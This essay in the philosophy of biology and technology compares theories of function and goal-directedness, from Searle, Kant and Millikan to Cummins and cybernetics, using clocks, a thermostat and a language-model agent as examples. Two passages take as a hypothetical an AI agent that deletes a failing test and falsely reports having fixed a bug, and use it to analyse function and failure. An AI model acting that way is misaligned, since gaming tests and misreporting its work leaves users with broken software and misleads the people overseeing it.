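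According to Searle, a statement about a function, like a report of a mental state, can become false when one description of an activity is replaced with another description of the same activity. Oars are for rowing, which he describes as exerting pressure on water relative to a fixed fulcrum, but he denies that oars are for exerting such pressure. Statements about causes stay true under this kind of replacement. Searle takes the resemblance between statements about functions and reports of mental states as a sign that functions involve minds.

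The example is shaky because the two expressions do not refer to the same activity. A motor-driven paddle wheel exerts pressure on water relative to a fixed axle, but nobody is rowing. It is therefore no surprise that one expression cannot replace the other. If a description fit rowing exactly, an engineer might be quite happy to call that the function of oars.

Even with a better example, the inference from failed substitution to minds would be weak, because substitution also fails in sentences that have nothing to do with minds. It fails in sentences about the expansion of metals and about numbers, and nobody concludes that either depends on observers. Suppose a metal pendulum has grown longer because the room warmed to 29.8°C, which is also the melting point of gallium. It would be wrong to explain the change by saying that the room warmed to the melting point of gallium, since gallium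 has nothing to do with it. Similarly, eight is necessarily greater than seven, and eight is the number of planets, but the number of planets is not necessarily greater than seven, because there might have been fewer.

Searle could reply that he was contrasting functions with causes, not with explanations. That contrast is sound, since "A caused B" generally passes the substitution test, while "B happened because A did" may not. But it suggests a simpler account of the oars. Saying what a part is for explains something, such as why the part is there or how the whole works, and function statements resist substitution because explanations do. If Searle answered that explanations also depend on minds, every explanation in physics would become observer-relative too, and he would lose the contrast he was trying to draw.

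Searle was right to rest his case on the norm, because the arguments from thumping hearts, causes and colds persuade only someone who already accepts that causes cannot supply a norm, and the argument from oars does not help.

### How far physical structure decides

People can't assign any function to any object. Searle recognizes this when he distinguishes screwdrivers from money. A banknote serves as money because people collectively accept it as money, and its physical structure hardly matters. A screwdriver drives screws because it is hard and has the right shape, and collective acceptance couldn't replace these features.

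Kroes argues that Searle's own account may leave observers no role in determining an object's function. He compares the statement that an object has the function of driving screws with the statement that its physical structure enables it to drive screws under certain conditions. If we set broken screwdrivers aside, the first statement implies the second. Searle also writes that we have no metaphysical doubts about whether something is really a screwdriver, because its sheer physical features enable it to function as one. This suggests that the second statement also implies the first. Calling the object a screwdriver would then add nothing to a description of its structure.

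Kroes thinks that judging malfunction depends on observers' purposes. As a screwdriver wears down, it becomes a bad screwdriver and eventually stops being a screwdriver at all. We can't settle whether it is still a screwdriver before judging how good it is, because it counts as one only if it can drive screws *adequately*, and Kroes doubts that anyone can find a criterion for this that makes no hidden appeal to purposes. He concludes that technical artefacts have a dual nature, physical and intentional, and that an adequate theory has to combine the two. For example, the slow clock loses ten minutes a day because of its pendulum, but whether that is too much depends on people and their needs, and in Descartes' day it was acceptable.

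Miller objects to the word "observer-relative". In its standard sense, he says, a feature is relative to observers if it depends on how they perceive the thing or what they believe about it, and in that sense the claim about artefacts is false. If the members of a hippie community, under the influence of drugs, all saw an ice-cream cone as a screwdriver, it would still be an ice-cream cone. So belief is not sufficient, and Miller argues that it isn't necessary either. Robinson Crusoe builds a new tool for opening coconuts but has become such a pessimist that he thinks it cannot work. Friday opens coconuts with it, but because Crusoe has given him hallucinogenic drugs, he believes that he never succeeds. Nobody believes that the tool is a coconut opener, but it is one because Crusoe designed it to open coconuts and Friday uses it to do so.

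Miller accepts that artefacts require intentions, because people design and use them. But if Searle means only that the intentions of designers and users are states of somebody's mind, his claim is trivial, because that is true of all intentions.

Searle can partly defend himself, because he explicitly counts makers, designers and owners among the "observers and users", and his formula for the screwdriver is satisfied if people *made* the object for the purpose. The coconut opener meets that condition. It is harder to reconcile with his further claim that an object must seem to be a screwdriver to be one, unless, as Kroes reads him, designing or using something as a screwdriver counts as a way of its "seeming" to be one. "Trivial" is also too harsh, because Elder denies that anybody's intentions settle what floor lamps are for. But Miller's cases do show that "observer" is a misleading word,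 since the intentions of the people who make and use a kitchen clock affect its function, while a passer-by who takes it for a barometer has no effect on it.

### Thirsty lawns and thinking machines

Goals need separate treatment because the system itself is supposed to pursue them. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle approaches them through three sentences. "I am thirsty" ascribes a real mental state to the speaker, and it is true if the speaker feels thirst, which includes a desire to drink. "My lawn is thirsty" ascribes no mental state. The speaker describes the lawn as if it were thirsty because it is short of water, and a person short of water would be thirsty. The third is that the French words "j'ai grand soif" mean "I am very thirsty". This is literally true, but the words have their meaning only because French speakers use them that way.

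The speaker's thirst has intrinsic intentionality and the French words have derived intentionality. Searle says that the lawn has only as-if intentionality, meaning that it behaves as though it had intentionality but has none. He warns against counting this as a further kind of intentionality. He says the same of the thermostat that "perceives" changes in temperature and the carburettor that "knows" when to enrich the mixture. He sees no harm in such remarks and even expects them to become literal as the metaphors die. In his view, the only mistake is to think that we can learn anything about minds from them. He had already explained in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle 1980) why they come so naturally. Our tools are extensions of our purposes, so we extend our own intentionality to them and say that an automatic door knows when to open.

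He defends the distinction by asking what would happen without it. Drop a stone, and it behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth and were following the rule

s = ½gt²,

where s is the distance it has fallen, g the acceleration due to gravity and t the time since its release. Everything in the universe obeys laws of nature, so everything behaves as if it were following some rule or carrying out some project. If behaving this way were enough for having a mind, everything would have one. Searle also quotes a pharmacology journal that calls the gut a highly intelligent organ with a "decision making ability", and he doubts that anybody could seriously put its decisions on a level with those of the brain. He admits that there are marginal cases, such as grasshoppers and fleas.

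This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that lawful behaviour is enough, but it does not work against someone who distinguishes the stone from the thermostat. A stone that lands on a table stays there, whereas a thermostat keeps the boiler running longer if somebody opens a window. Searle would still deny intentionality to both, because he thinks it requires consciousness. He maintains that even an unconscious belief must be the sort of thing that could become conscious. Nothing in a thermostat meets that requirement, and improving the thermostat would not help.

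He extends the verdict to computers with a thought experiment known as the Chinese room. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room with batches of Chinese writing and uses rules in English to work out which symbols to hand out in response to others, identifying them only by shape. Unknown to the person inside, the incoming symbols are questions about a story, and the outgoing ones are answers as good as a native speaker's. The person does everything a computer does when it runs a program, but still understands no Chinese. So running a program cannot be sufficient for understanding, however good the answers are.

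Many people reply that the person is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rules and the paper, and that the system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the person could memorize the rules and do all the work in their head. The whole system would then be inside the person, who still wouldn't understand Chinese. Critics can say that one head might hold two systems, only one of which understands Chinese. Searle replies that the only reason to believe this is that the answers are good, and whether good answers show understanding is the point in dispute. He says that he understands German partially, while a computer's understanding is "zero". He still believes that some machines can think, because he considers brains to be machines, and he holds that anything with the same causal powers as a brain could think too.

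### How readily people see purposes

If people extend their own intentionality to things that have none, psychologists should be able to observe it. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short animated film in which two triangles and a disc move around, in and out of a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked 34 of the students to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, while the others wrote about living beings, usually people, who chased, fought and hid from one another.

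Deborah Kelemen and colleagues looked for the same tendency in people trained to resist it. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013), they asked physical scientists at leading American universities to judge explanations true or false, some under time pressure and others with no time limit. Some of the explanations made unwarranted appeals to a purpose in nature, such as that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe. The scientists accepted more of these under time pressure, although they remained accurate on the control statements. Overall, they accepted fewer than students and other members of the public, but no fewer than humanities scholars. Kelemen and her colleagues think that people explain nature by purpose by default, and that education suppresses this tendency but doesn't remove it. A more modest interpretation is that hurried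 readers take the statement about trees to mean only that animals depend on the oxygen, which is true.

People's responses to machines are more mixed. Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, gave 106 Italian speakers 34 picture stories about a humanoid robot called iCub. Each story had three photographs above a slider between two explanations. One was mechanical and might mention calibration, while the other mentioned a mental state such as curiosity. On a scale from 0 (wholly mechanical) to 100 (wholly mental), the average was 40.73, and averages for individual stories ranged from 10.07 to 78.16. Among the 89 participants with no experience of robots, 62 leaned towards mechanical explanations on average and 27 towards mental ones.

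Marchesi and colleagues stress that the overall average differs significantly from zero. That is easy to achieve, since an average near zero would require nearly everyone to push the slider to the mechanical end nearly every time. Averages for individual stories varied, exceeding 50 in 8 of the 13 stories in which the robot appears with one or more people, but in only 1 of the other 21. The researchers looked for a common factor behind the answers and concluded that the presence of people was not one. Still, the averages suggest that participants were responding to something in the scenes and not attributing minds to the robot at random. The study did not test the same scenes with a human in the robot's place, because people found mechanical explanations of human behaviour too strange.

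*Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition*, a 2020 review, describes two other experiments that compared robots with people. In one, a brain-imaging study, areas involved in thinking about other minds became active when participants dealt with a human partner but not when they dealt with a robot or a computer program. In the other, participants attributed intentions to human agents significantly more often than to artificial ones. So people who describe a machine in mental terms may not treat it as they treat one another, which is what Searle would expect if much of this talk is only as-if.

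These findings show that people attribute purposes freely and sometimes wrongly, but not that purposes exist only because people attribute them. People also see faces in clouds and electrical sockets, yet real faces exist. Calling an attribution excessive presupposes a standard of correct attribution. Kelemen and her colleagues could count it as a mistake to attribute a purpose to oxygen production only because they had some idea of when an explanation by purpose is warranted. If observers simply conferred purposes on things, it would be hard to say what the hurried scientists got wrong.

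Searle can answer this because his view includes tests for whether an attribution is correct. Attributing a goal to something is correct if it has the relevant mental state, which triangles do not. Attributing a function to something is correct if the function fits the purposes of the relevant people. By these tests, Heider and Simmel's students were wrong about the triangles but may have been right about the film, since its makers arranged the movements and could have meant them to look like a chase. But Searle's opponents have standards too. Someone who thinks that functions depend on history can equally say that the hurried scientists were wrong, since helping animals is not why trees produce oxygen. The experiments therefore do not favour Searle over his opponents.

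### The four devices

Searle holds that the pendulum clock has the function of telling the time because people made it and use it for that. If it loses ten minutes a day, it is malfunctioning, and anyone who knows what its owners need can check this. If an object's hands happened to turn at the same rate, but nobody had made it as a clock or used it as one, it would not be malfunctioning. Searle's account can therefore explain malfunction, although it leaves open what to say when maker and owner want different things.

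The radio-controlled clock has the same function and no more of a goal. Radio pulses reach the mechanism, and the hands then move until their position matches the signal. These facts are intrinsic, but the movement counts as a *correction* only because people want to know the time. People also gave the pulses their meaning, since a train of pulses stands for three o'clock only by convention.

A thermostat illustrates most of Searle's distinctions. The bending of its metal strip is intrinsic. The numeral 20 on its dial has derived intentionality, and people have assigned it the function of keeping the household comfortable. Its "trying" to do so is only as-if intentionality. When the boiler breaks down and the room falls to 12 degrees, only the household's desires go unsatisfied, because the thermostat has none.

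The same conclusion applies to the language-model agent. Its sentences have derived intentionality, so if it reports that it has repaired a fault when it hasn't, the report is literally and objectively false. But the program does not believe the report or intend to mislead anyone. Suppose the agent deletes a failing test, and its users argue about whether it wanted to fix the program or only to make the tests pass. In Searle's view it wanted neither, so their question has no correct answer if they mean "wanted" literally. They can still ask what in the program led to the deletion and whether it will happen again, and the answers do not depend on how anyone describes the agent.

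## The view that functions are fixed by history or by causal role

Searle treats hearts and clocks alike, as things to which people have assigned functions. Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), separates them. In a watch, he says, each part is there for the sake of the others, but no part produces another. A watch doesn't make other watches, replace parts it has lost or repair itself when it goes wrong. Its parts were shaped by a person who had an idea of the whole. A tree, however, produces other trees and turns what it takes in into its own kind of material. Its parts also keep one another alive, since the tree produces the leaves but dies if it repeatedly loses them. Kant calls such a thing a natural purpose, a product of nature that is in a way both cause and effect of itself.

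Being useful is not enough to make something a natural purpose (*Naturzweck*). Snow protects crops from frost and lets people travel by sleigh, and sea currents carry driftwood to people in frozen regions. Kant thinks it would be presumptuous to infer that the snow falls or the currents flow for those people's benefit, because natural causes would explain both even if nobody gained anything. *The Inexplicability of Kant's Naturzweck* takes him to require that the benefit help bring the thing about. Artefacts easily meet that requirement. In Kant's example, the thought of the rent a house would produce led someone to build it, but nobody has observed a thought of that kind producing a tree.

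Later in the book, Kant distinguishes two claims. One is that only a cause acting on intentions could produce organisms. The other is that human minds can make sense of organisms only by thinking of them as if such a cause had produced them. He accepts only the second. He says we add purposes to nature in thought rather than observe them there, as anatomists do when they assume that no part of an animal is there for nothing. He calls this principle regulative because it guides inquiry without establishing what the objects are like. Searle thinks talk of natural functions depends on values that people might not have had, whereas Kant thinks it depends on a limit of human understanding that nobody can set aside. Kant leaves open whether nature could produce organisms without any intention, but he thinks it absurd to hope that another Newton will explain even a blade of grass by laws that no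 intention has ordered.

Darwin gave people reason to hope for such an explanation, because under natural selection a benefit can help bring something about without anyone thinking of it. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, which inherited similar hearts. Several philosophers have since argued that to have a function is to have a history like this.

### Being there because of what it does

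In 1973 the American philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if two things are true:

1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

The kitchen clock is on the wall because it tells the time, and it tells the household the time as a result of being there. It also ticks, but nobody hung it up for that, so ticking is not its function. The second condition, that the function must result from the thing's being there, rules out cases such as oxygen in the blood. Oxygen is there because it combines with haemoglobin, but combining with haemoglobin is how it gets there, not a result of its being there. In *Functions*, Godfrey-Smith (1993) credits Wright's article with redirecting the debate and describes much of the later literature as a refinement of Wright's idea, even where its writers would deny it.

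Neither clause mentions the speaker's values, so Wright's definition would make functions independent of them. The word "because" is a problem, since what the clock does today cannot be why somebody hung it up last year. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, points out that at most the designer's *belief* that an artefact will do something helps to explain why it is there, and such a belief may be false. A clock that has never worked is on the wall because someone expected it to tell the time. It fails Wright's clauses because it doesn't tell the time, although its owner would say that it is supposed to.

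Christopher Boorse showed in 1976 that the definition also counts some effects as functions when they are not. A scientist notices a break in a hose that carries chlorine gas, but the escaping gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The break is still there because it releases gas, and the release of gas is a consequence of the break. Releasing gas is therefore the break's function according to Wright's clauses.

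### Proper functions

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, avoids both difficulties by looking at what came before a thing instead of what the thing does now. Her full definition takes up two chapters of a book she published in 1984. In rough outline, a thing has F as a *proper function* if it meets one of two conditions:

1. It is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier things that actually did F, partly because of the features it shares with them, and it exists because they did F.
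2. An earlier device produced it, that device had F as its own proper function, and such devices normally get F done by producing things of this kind.

Hearts satisfy the first condition, but the break in the hose satisfies neither. It is not a copy of earlier breaks, and nothing with a proper function produced it to let out gas.

The second condition gives rise to *derived* proper functions. Millikan's best-known example is the chameleon. The mechanism that changes its skin colour has the function of hiding the animal against its background. On a new background, this mechanism may produce a pattern that no chameleon has had before, but the pattern still has the function of hiding this chameleon in this place. If the mechanism malfunctions and produces the wrong pattern, that pattern has the same function but cannot perform it.

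An artefact can get its function from both the history of earlier copies and its maker's intention. A pendulum clock is copied from earlier clocks, which people kept making because they told the time, and it is also the product of a clockmaker's intention. Millikan argues that intentions have proper functions too, and that these match what the person intends, so the function of an intention to make a timekeeper is to produce one. A clock designed on an entirely new principle can therefore have the function of telling the time from its first day, even if it never runs.

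Millikan thinks that theories of function based on what things can do now fail mainly because they cannot account for defective things. Some can openers won't open a can, and some diseased hearts cannot pump. Saying that *typical* can openers work does not explain what makes a useless one a can opener. Typical members of a kind may even fail more often than not, as mating displays perhaps do. Resemblance does not explain it either, because a piece of driftwood may look just like an oar without being one, and a can opener of radically new design may look like no earlier can opener. Millikan also distinguishes defective cases from borderline ones. A monograph, for example, may only just count as a book without being a defective book.

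Her other argument concerns normal conditions. A mouse can usually escape from a cat, but its inability to do so under water or at a thousand degrees isn't a defect. Anyone who defines purposes by present abilities must therefore say in which conditions the abilities count. These can't simply be average conditions. If someone threw every mouse except one into outer space, the average conditions for mice would be those of outer space, where the remaining mouse would mainly be disposed to explode. Millikan concludes that we have to look at the conditions in which mice have lived and in which their abilities helped them to survive.

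In 1672 the French astronomer Jean Richer took a pendulum clock from Paris to Cayenne, near the equator, where it lost about two and a half minutes a day because gravity is weaker there. The clock had not developed a fault, but one can say so only by treating Paris as the place where it was supposed to keep correct time. Paris is that place because someone had adjusted the clock there, which is a fact about its history and not about its present behaviour.

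### What Searle's objections come to

Searle objected that his heart would still function to pump blood even if every theory of how hearts came to be reproduced were false. Millikan can reply that "function" has two uses. A rock can *function as* a paperweight whatever its history, and in that sense the heart would still function as a pump. Millikan is defining the second use, in which a heart can *have the function* of pumping even after it has stopped.

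She also denies that her definition describes what people have in mind when they speak of functions. William Harvey worked out what the heart does more than two centuries before Darwin's theory. Her definition is theoretical, like the discovery that the disease people called consumption was mostly tuberculosis. People could recognize consumption long before anyone knew about the bacterium, and they can likewise recognize functions by various signs without knowing what having a function consists in. This reply also somewhat weakens Searle's example of colds, since spreading a virus can be a proper function of the features that let the virus make people sneeze, even if that sounds odd.

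The objection about the missing norm is harder to answer. Millikan holds that the right kind of history is enough to set a norm. The history that makes something a can opener also determines what can openers are for, so one that cannot open cans falls short of a standard that applies to it. A critic may object that comparing the can opener with anything, even the other things in the drawer, yields a standard in that sense. But the success of earlier can openers explains why this one exists, and the other things in the drawer don't.

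Searle could still ask why anyone should care whether a thing does what its ancestors did, and perhaps nobody should. History can supply a standard that a thing may meet or miss, but not a reason to want the thing to meet it. A tapeworm's hooks have failed if they don't grip, even though the patient is glad. Searle is right to look for the reason in somebody's values, but he has not shown that people must have such a reason before a thing can malfunction.

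### Causal roles

Cummins rejects an assumption that Wright and Millikan share, which is that a thing's function explains why it is there. He criticizes Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel, who had tried to turn statements about functions into logical deductions. One cannot deduce that an animal has a heart from the circulation of its blood, because an artificial pump would do as well. Nor can one deduce that it has a left kidney from the removal of waste, which the right kidney could manage alone. Cummins adds that even a successful deduction might explain nothing. One can calculate a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height. He thinks philosophers have confused evidence with explanation. Photosynthesis is good evidence that a plant contains chlorophyll because the chlorophyll explains the photosynthesis, and not the other way round.

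Cummins grants that artefacts are different. If someone asks why a sundial has an upright piece, we can answer that its shadow shows the time, since that was the maker's reason for putting it there. But he also imagines a sundial that nobody made. When an ancient building collapsed, a fragment of stone fell on a mosaic of the zodiac and stuck there, and local people have told the time by it for centuries. Showing the time is now the fragment's function, but the fragment is there because it fell, not because it shows the time.

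Cummins holds that scientists use functions to explain how a larger system does something. They break down a complicated capacity of the system into simpler capacities of its parts, much as a flow chart breaks down a task. A part has the function of doing F, relative to such an analysis, if it can do F and the analysis explains the system's capacity partly by its doing F. For example, the heart has the function of pumping relative to an analysis of how the body moves oxygen and food around.

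A part's function therefore depends on which capacity one wants to explain. A doctor explaining how the chest makes the sounds heard through a stethoscope will say that the heart functions as a source of thumps. Someone explaining how the pendulum clock keeps roughly in step with the day will say that the pendulum regulates the wheels. But one can also explain the clock's capacity to lose exactly ten minutes a day, and in that explanation the extra 14 millimetres of pendulum perform their function perfectly.

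This makes functions relative to a chosen capacity, but not quite observer-relative in Searle's sense. Once someone has chosen the capacity, the pendulum's contribution to it is a fact about the clock, and the pendulum would contribute whether or not anyone analysed the clock. Similarly, someone who asks how far away Leeds is must choose a starting point, but the distance from York to Leeds does not depend on that choice.

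Cummins' causal-role account has trouble with malfunction, as Brown's reading of Descartes did. For Cummins, something that functions as a pump must be capable of pumping, so a heart that cannot pump doesn't function as one, and his analysis doesn't imply that it should. Millikan also notes that, on Cummins' account, clouds arguably have the function of making rain when we are explaining how soil stays moist. She agrees that they function as rain-makers but thinks they have no purpose. Many philosophers of biology now accept both notions of function, using history to explain why a part exists and causal role to explain how it works. That seems sensible, as long as nobody uses one notion to answer a question about the other.

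### Parts that keep the whole going

Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno tried in 2009 to find a standard in the present organization of living things, as Kant's description of the tree might suggest. On their organizational account, a part has a function if three conditions hold:

1. The part contributes to maintaining the organization of the system it belongs to.
2. That organization in turn produces and maintains the part.
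3. The system has different parts that contribute to its upkeep in different ways.

The heart supplies the body with blood, and the body supplies and repairs the heart. A candle flame meets something like the first two conditions, since its heat melts and vaporizes the wax that feeds it. But it has no distinct parts with distinct jobs, so it fails the third condition and has no functions on this account.

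The account doesn't require an animal to have ancestors, and it gives the norm a different source from Millikan's. An animal exists only as long as its parts do enough of their work, so the standard they have to meet is a condition of the animal's own existence, whatever any onlooker values. Searle would say that this is still only a fact about causes, and that calling death a failure brings in the value of survival. Defenders of the organizational account reply that the animal's activity makes the difference between living and dying matter to the animal, whereas nothing matters to a stone rolling downhill. Whether that amounts to a "should" is debatable. Reproductive organs are another problem for the account, because they do little to maintain the individual that has them. The three philosophers respond by extending the self-maintaining system beyond the individual to include a succession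 of parents and offspring.

Clocks fail the second condition for the reason Kant gave. A stopped clock will probably outlast a running one, because its parts do not wear. Telling the time does help maintain a clock when its owner has it repaired for that reason. But this maintenance depends on the owner, so the self-maintaining system is at best the household or the society that makes clocks, and a clock can have a function only as part of that larger system.

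### The man from the swamp

In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined standing beside a dead tree in a swamp when lightning destroys him and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. This replica, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson argued that it has no thoughts and means nothing by its words, because it has never had dealings with the things those words are about. The story also raises a problem for historical accounts of function. Swampman has something in its chest that pumps blood, but these accounts imply that pumping blood is not its function, because neither evolution nor a designer put it there.

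Millikan accepts the consequence. She says that the apparent heart of a similar accidental double does not have the function of circulating blood, and that none of the double's parts could be defective, because no norms apply to it. She compares the double to fool's gold, which people can mistake for gold even when they know what "gold" means. In the actual world, nothing so intricate exists without the right kind of history, so a thing's intricacy is a reliable sign that its parts have functions. But intricacy does not give the parts their functions, just as turning litmus paper red does not make a liquid an acid.

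This is hard to accept in the case of a heart. If the original man had a leaking valve, his replica would have one too, and a doctor would not think the diagnosis depended on whether the patient had parents. If Swampman later had children, their hearts would be copies of a heart that had kept its owner alive, so by Millikan's first condition they would have the function of pumping. Swampman and his child could then have exactly similar leaking hearts, but only the child's would count as defective.

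Millikan's comparison with fool's gold assumes that history determines whether something has a function, as atomic number determines whether something is gold. But a defender of the organizational account could say that self-maintenance determines this, in which case Swampman's heart has its function from the moment lightning creates him. The thought experiment cannot settle which theory is right, since both explain why hearts ordinarily show the signs of function. It shows, though, that history is a less natural basis for the norms of medicine than for those of engineering. If lightning produced an object just like the slow clock, many people would hesitate to say that it was keeping bad time.

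### What did the frog's ancestors catch?

Frogs snap at small dark things that move past them. In a pond these are mostly insects, but in a laboratory a frog will also snap at pellets. A frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake if the function of snapping is to catch food, but not if the function is to catch small, dark, moving things.

According to the standard formula, as Buller gives it, a trait has the function of producing an effect if the trait was at some point selected over alternatives because it had produced that effect. The formula doesn't say how to describe the effect, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot determine which description is correct. The ancestral frogs that caught food were the same frogs that caught small, dark, moving things, so both descriptions pick out frogs with the same number of offspring.

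Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* helps to some extent. He describes a toy in which balls of several sizes drop through holes and only the smallest, which all happen to be green, reach the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects for smallness, because colour does not affect whether a ball drops. With the frog, however, both properties have effects. Being dark and moving sets off the tongue, and being nutritious keeps the frog alive. Millikan looks to the parts of the frog that use the catch, and concludes that the function is to get food into the stomach. Karen Neander looks to the part that responds, and concludes that the function of the detector in the frog's visual system is to pick out small, dark, moving things. Both may be right about different parts of the animal. On that view, the detector works properly when it reacts to a pellet,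 while the feeding system as a whole fails.

Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, doubts that anyone can say what evolution selected for without some interpretation. His example is the device in a vending machine that rejects counterfeit coins. He says no deep fact about the device settles which of its rejections are errors, because that depends on the purposes of the people who use the machine. He challenges anyone who believes in deeper facts about more complicated systems to show which features supply them.

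Millikan would answer that the frog's stomach and the success of its ancestors help determine what its snapping is for. This reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it, because what the ancestors caught can be described as food, insects or protein. On all of these descriptions, a frog that snaps and misses has failed, and on none of them is the function of snapping to entertain onlookers. The uncertainty therefore limits how precisely history can fix a function, but it does not show that observers can assign any function they like.

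### Whose history counts

A clock's function can be both observer-relative and a historical fact. It is observer-relative in Searle's broad sense, which covers makers as well as onlookers, because the history that fixes it includes what the clockmaker intended. But that intention is also a fact about the past, and no owner can change it by thinking differently today. The term "observer-relative" would be seriously misleading only if it suggested that the clock needs an observer now.

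Philosophers of technology disagree more about whose intentions belong in the history. In 1998 Beth Preston argued that one person's intention is not enough to give a thing a proper function, because a screwdriver would then acquire the proper function of opening paint tins whenever someone picked one up for that job. On her view, a thing's proper function is what people keep reproducing that kind of thing to do, and an occasional use gives it only a function in Cummins' sense. It follows that telling the time was not yet the proper function of the first pendulum clock, which Christiaan Huygens designed in 1656. Lucky charms are another awkward case, because people have copied them for centuries for an effect that no charm has ever had, so they lack the past successes that a history of reproduction requires.

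Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas object that a theory ought to give new inventions their functions from the start, since a prototype can fail just as the thousandth copy can. Their theory begins with a *use plan*, the series of actions by which someone uses a thing to reach a goal. For the pendulum clock, these are hanging it up, winding it every week and looking at the hands. People can ascribe a function to the clock if they have good reason to believe that it can do something that helps the plan succeed, and if the plan's designers chose the clock for that ability and passed the plan on to others. This offers an answer to Kroes's question of why a designer's intentions should outrank a user's, which is that the designer communicated a plan that others follow. A user who works out a new plan and passes it on becomes a designer too.

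Nobody made the accidental sundial and it is not a copy of anything, so on Preston's account it has only a causal role. But somebody long ago worked out how to read the stone's shadow and taught the neighbours, and on Houkes and Vermaas's account that is enough to give it the function of telling the time. Their verdict seems better, because a traveller who said that the stone was for sharpening knives would be wrong about local practice.

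Millikan and Searle disagree more deeply about whether functions explain intentions. Millikan accepts that an artefact can get its function from an intention, but she explains what the intention is about by the proper functions of the mechanisms that produced it. On her view, the clock's function depends on the clockmaker's intention, and ultimately on a history of selection that no mind directed. Searle does not explain intentions by functions, so he traces the clock's function no further than the clockmaker's intention. The clock example doesn't show who is right, since both agree that the clockmaker meant it to tell the time.

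### The four devices

On Millikan's account, the pendulum clock has the function of telling the time and performs it badly. History may also explain why the same error was acceptable in Descartes' day but is too large now. The standard has risen because clocks must now perform better to stay in production, and it need not depend on any speaker's opinion. On Cummins' account, the long pendulum simply helps make the clock run slow, and the parts of an object whose hands happened to turn at the same rate would have the same causal roles. On the organizational account, the clock has no function of its own.

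The radio-controlled clock resembles the chameleon. Its mechanism has the function of setting the hands to match the signal, so each position it gives them has the derived function of showing the right time. If interference leaves the hands at twenty past four when it is three o'clock, that position fails to perform its function. Cummins would explain the mechanism by its contribution to the clock's ability to stay accurate. The resetting makes no difference on the organizational account, because it does nothing to maintain the clock itself.

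A thermostat mounted above a radiator raises the frog's problem again, because its function could be described as responding to the air around it or to the room. But here we can ask the designers, who will say that the device is for controlling the room's temperature. Millikan can describe the trouble better than an owner who calls the thermostat broken, because it has no defect and is working in conditions unlike those in which earlier thermostats did their job. For Cummins, the thermostat's strip contributes as much to the chill at the far end of this room as it would to the warmth of a well-arranged one. The thermostat also doesn't maintain itself, although it may keep the household's pipes from freezing.

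The accounts differ most over the agent built on a language model. If its makers and user meant it to repair software, then repairing software is a derived function of the agent, and deleting a failing test is a failure even if every remaining test passes. On Cummins's account, an analyst can explain how the agent produces working programs or how it produces clean test reports, and the deletion contributes only to the second capacity. On Millikan's view, the agent's false report that it has repaired the fault is also a failure. Its sentences are copies of English forms that people have kept using partly because they convey information, and the false report does not perform that function, whether or not the program believes anything. Training may also give the model's internal states functions that no engineer intended, as learning does in animals. But nothing the agent does in the user's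 files keeps its own hardware running, so it fails the organizational test, as the pendulum clock does.

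## The view that goals are a matter of feedback and adaptation

Some scientists and philosophers think a system has a goal if it responds in the right way to whatever pushes it off course. On this view, goals are observable facts. For example, anyone can see a radio-controlled clock's hands return to the right time after someone has moved them, without knowing who made the clock or why people went on making clocks like it. The modern form of the view grew out of wartime work by Norbert Wiener, a mathematician, and Julian Bigelow, an engineer, who were trying to build a device that would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces to that work a short paper they wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. The paper helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals.

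### Four divisions of behaviour

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, consider only what goes into a thing and what comes out, and leave its inner structure aside. They divide behaviour four times:

1. Behaviour is *active* if the thing itself supplies the energy for it, and otherwise *passive*. A stone that someone throws is passive, and so is a soaring bird.
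2. Active behaviour is *purposeful* if one may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the thing reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. Otherwise it is random.
3. Purposeful behaviour involves *feedback* if signals from the goal modify it while it is going on. A snake striking at a frog moves too fast for that.
4. Behaviour with feedback is *predictive* if it anticipates. An amoeba merely follows whatever attracts it, but a cat runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be.

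They mean negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal causes a change that narrows the gap. They call purposeful behaviour of this kind teleological and point out that it requires no cause that comes later than its effect.

Rosenblueth and colleagues argue that only some machines are purposeful, contrary to the common opinion that all are. People design a roulette wheel to behave at random. They design a clock for a purpose, but its orderly movement does not head for any final condition. A torpedo that steers towards its target does head for one, and Rosenblueth and colleagues call such machines "intrinsically purposeful". So the torpedo, unlike the clock, has a goal as well as a function, and it has that goal regardless of what anyone thinks about the torpedo.

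A radio-controlled clock fits their definition almost word for word, because its hands reach a definite correlation in time with a distant transmitter. Suppose that at two in the morning the signal arrives and the clock shows eight seconds before two. The error e, the signalled time minus the displayed time, is 8 seconds. The mechanism moves the hands forward by ke, where k is a number fixed by the design, and the error that remains is

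e′ = (1 − k)e.

Ignoring what the clock gains or loses between corrections, if k is 1, as it should be, a single correction removes the error. If k is 0.5, the error halves every night. If k is 2.5, the correction overshoots by more than the original error, and on successive nights the clock is 8 seconds slow, 12 fast, 18 slow and 27 fast. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe the same problem in a machine that chases a moving light and swings more and more widely from side to side. They compare it with patients whose cerebellum is damaged. Such a patient sits quietly until asked to lift a glass of water, and then the hand shakes more and more as the glass nears the mouth.

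Suppose a pendulum clock and a radio-controlled clock each have a movement that loses ten minutes a day. After six days the pendulum clock is an hour slow, but the radio-controlled clock has never been more than ten minutes slow, because a radio signal corrects it every night.

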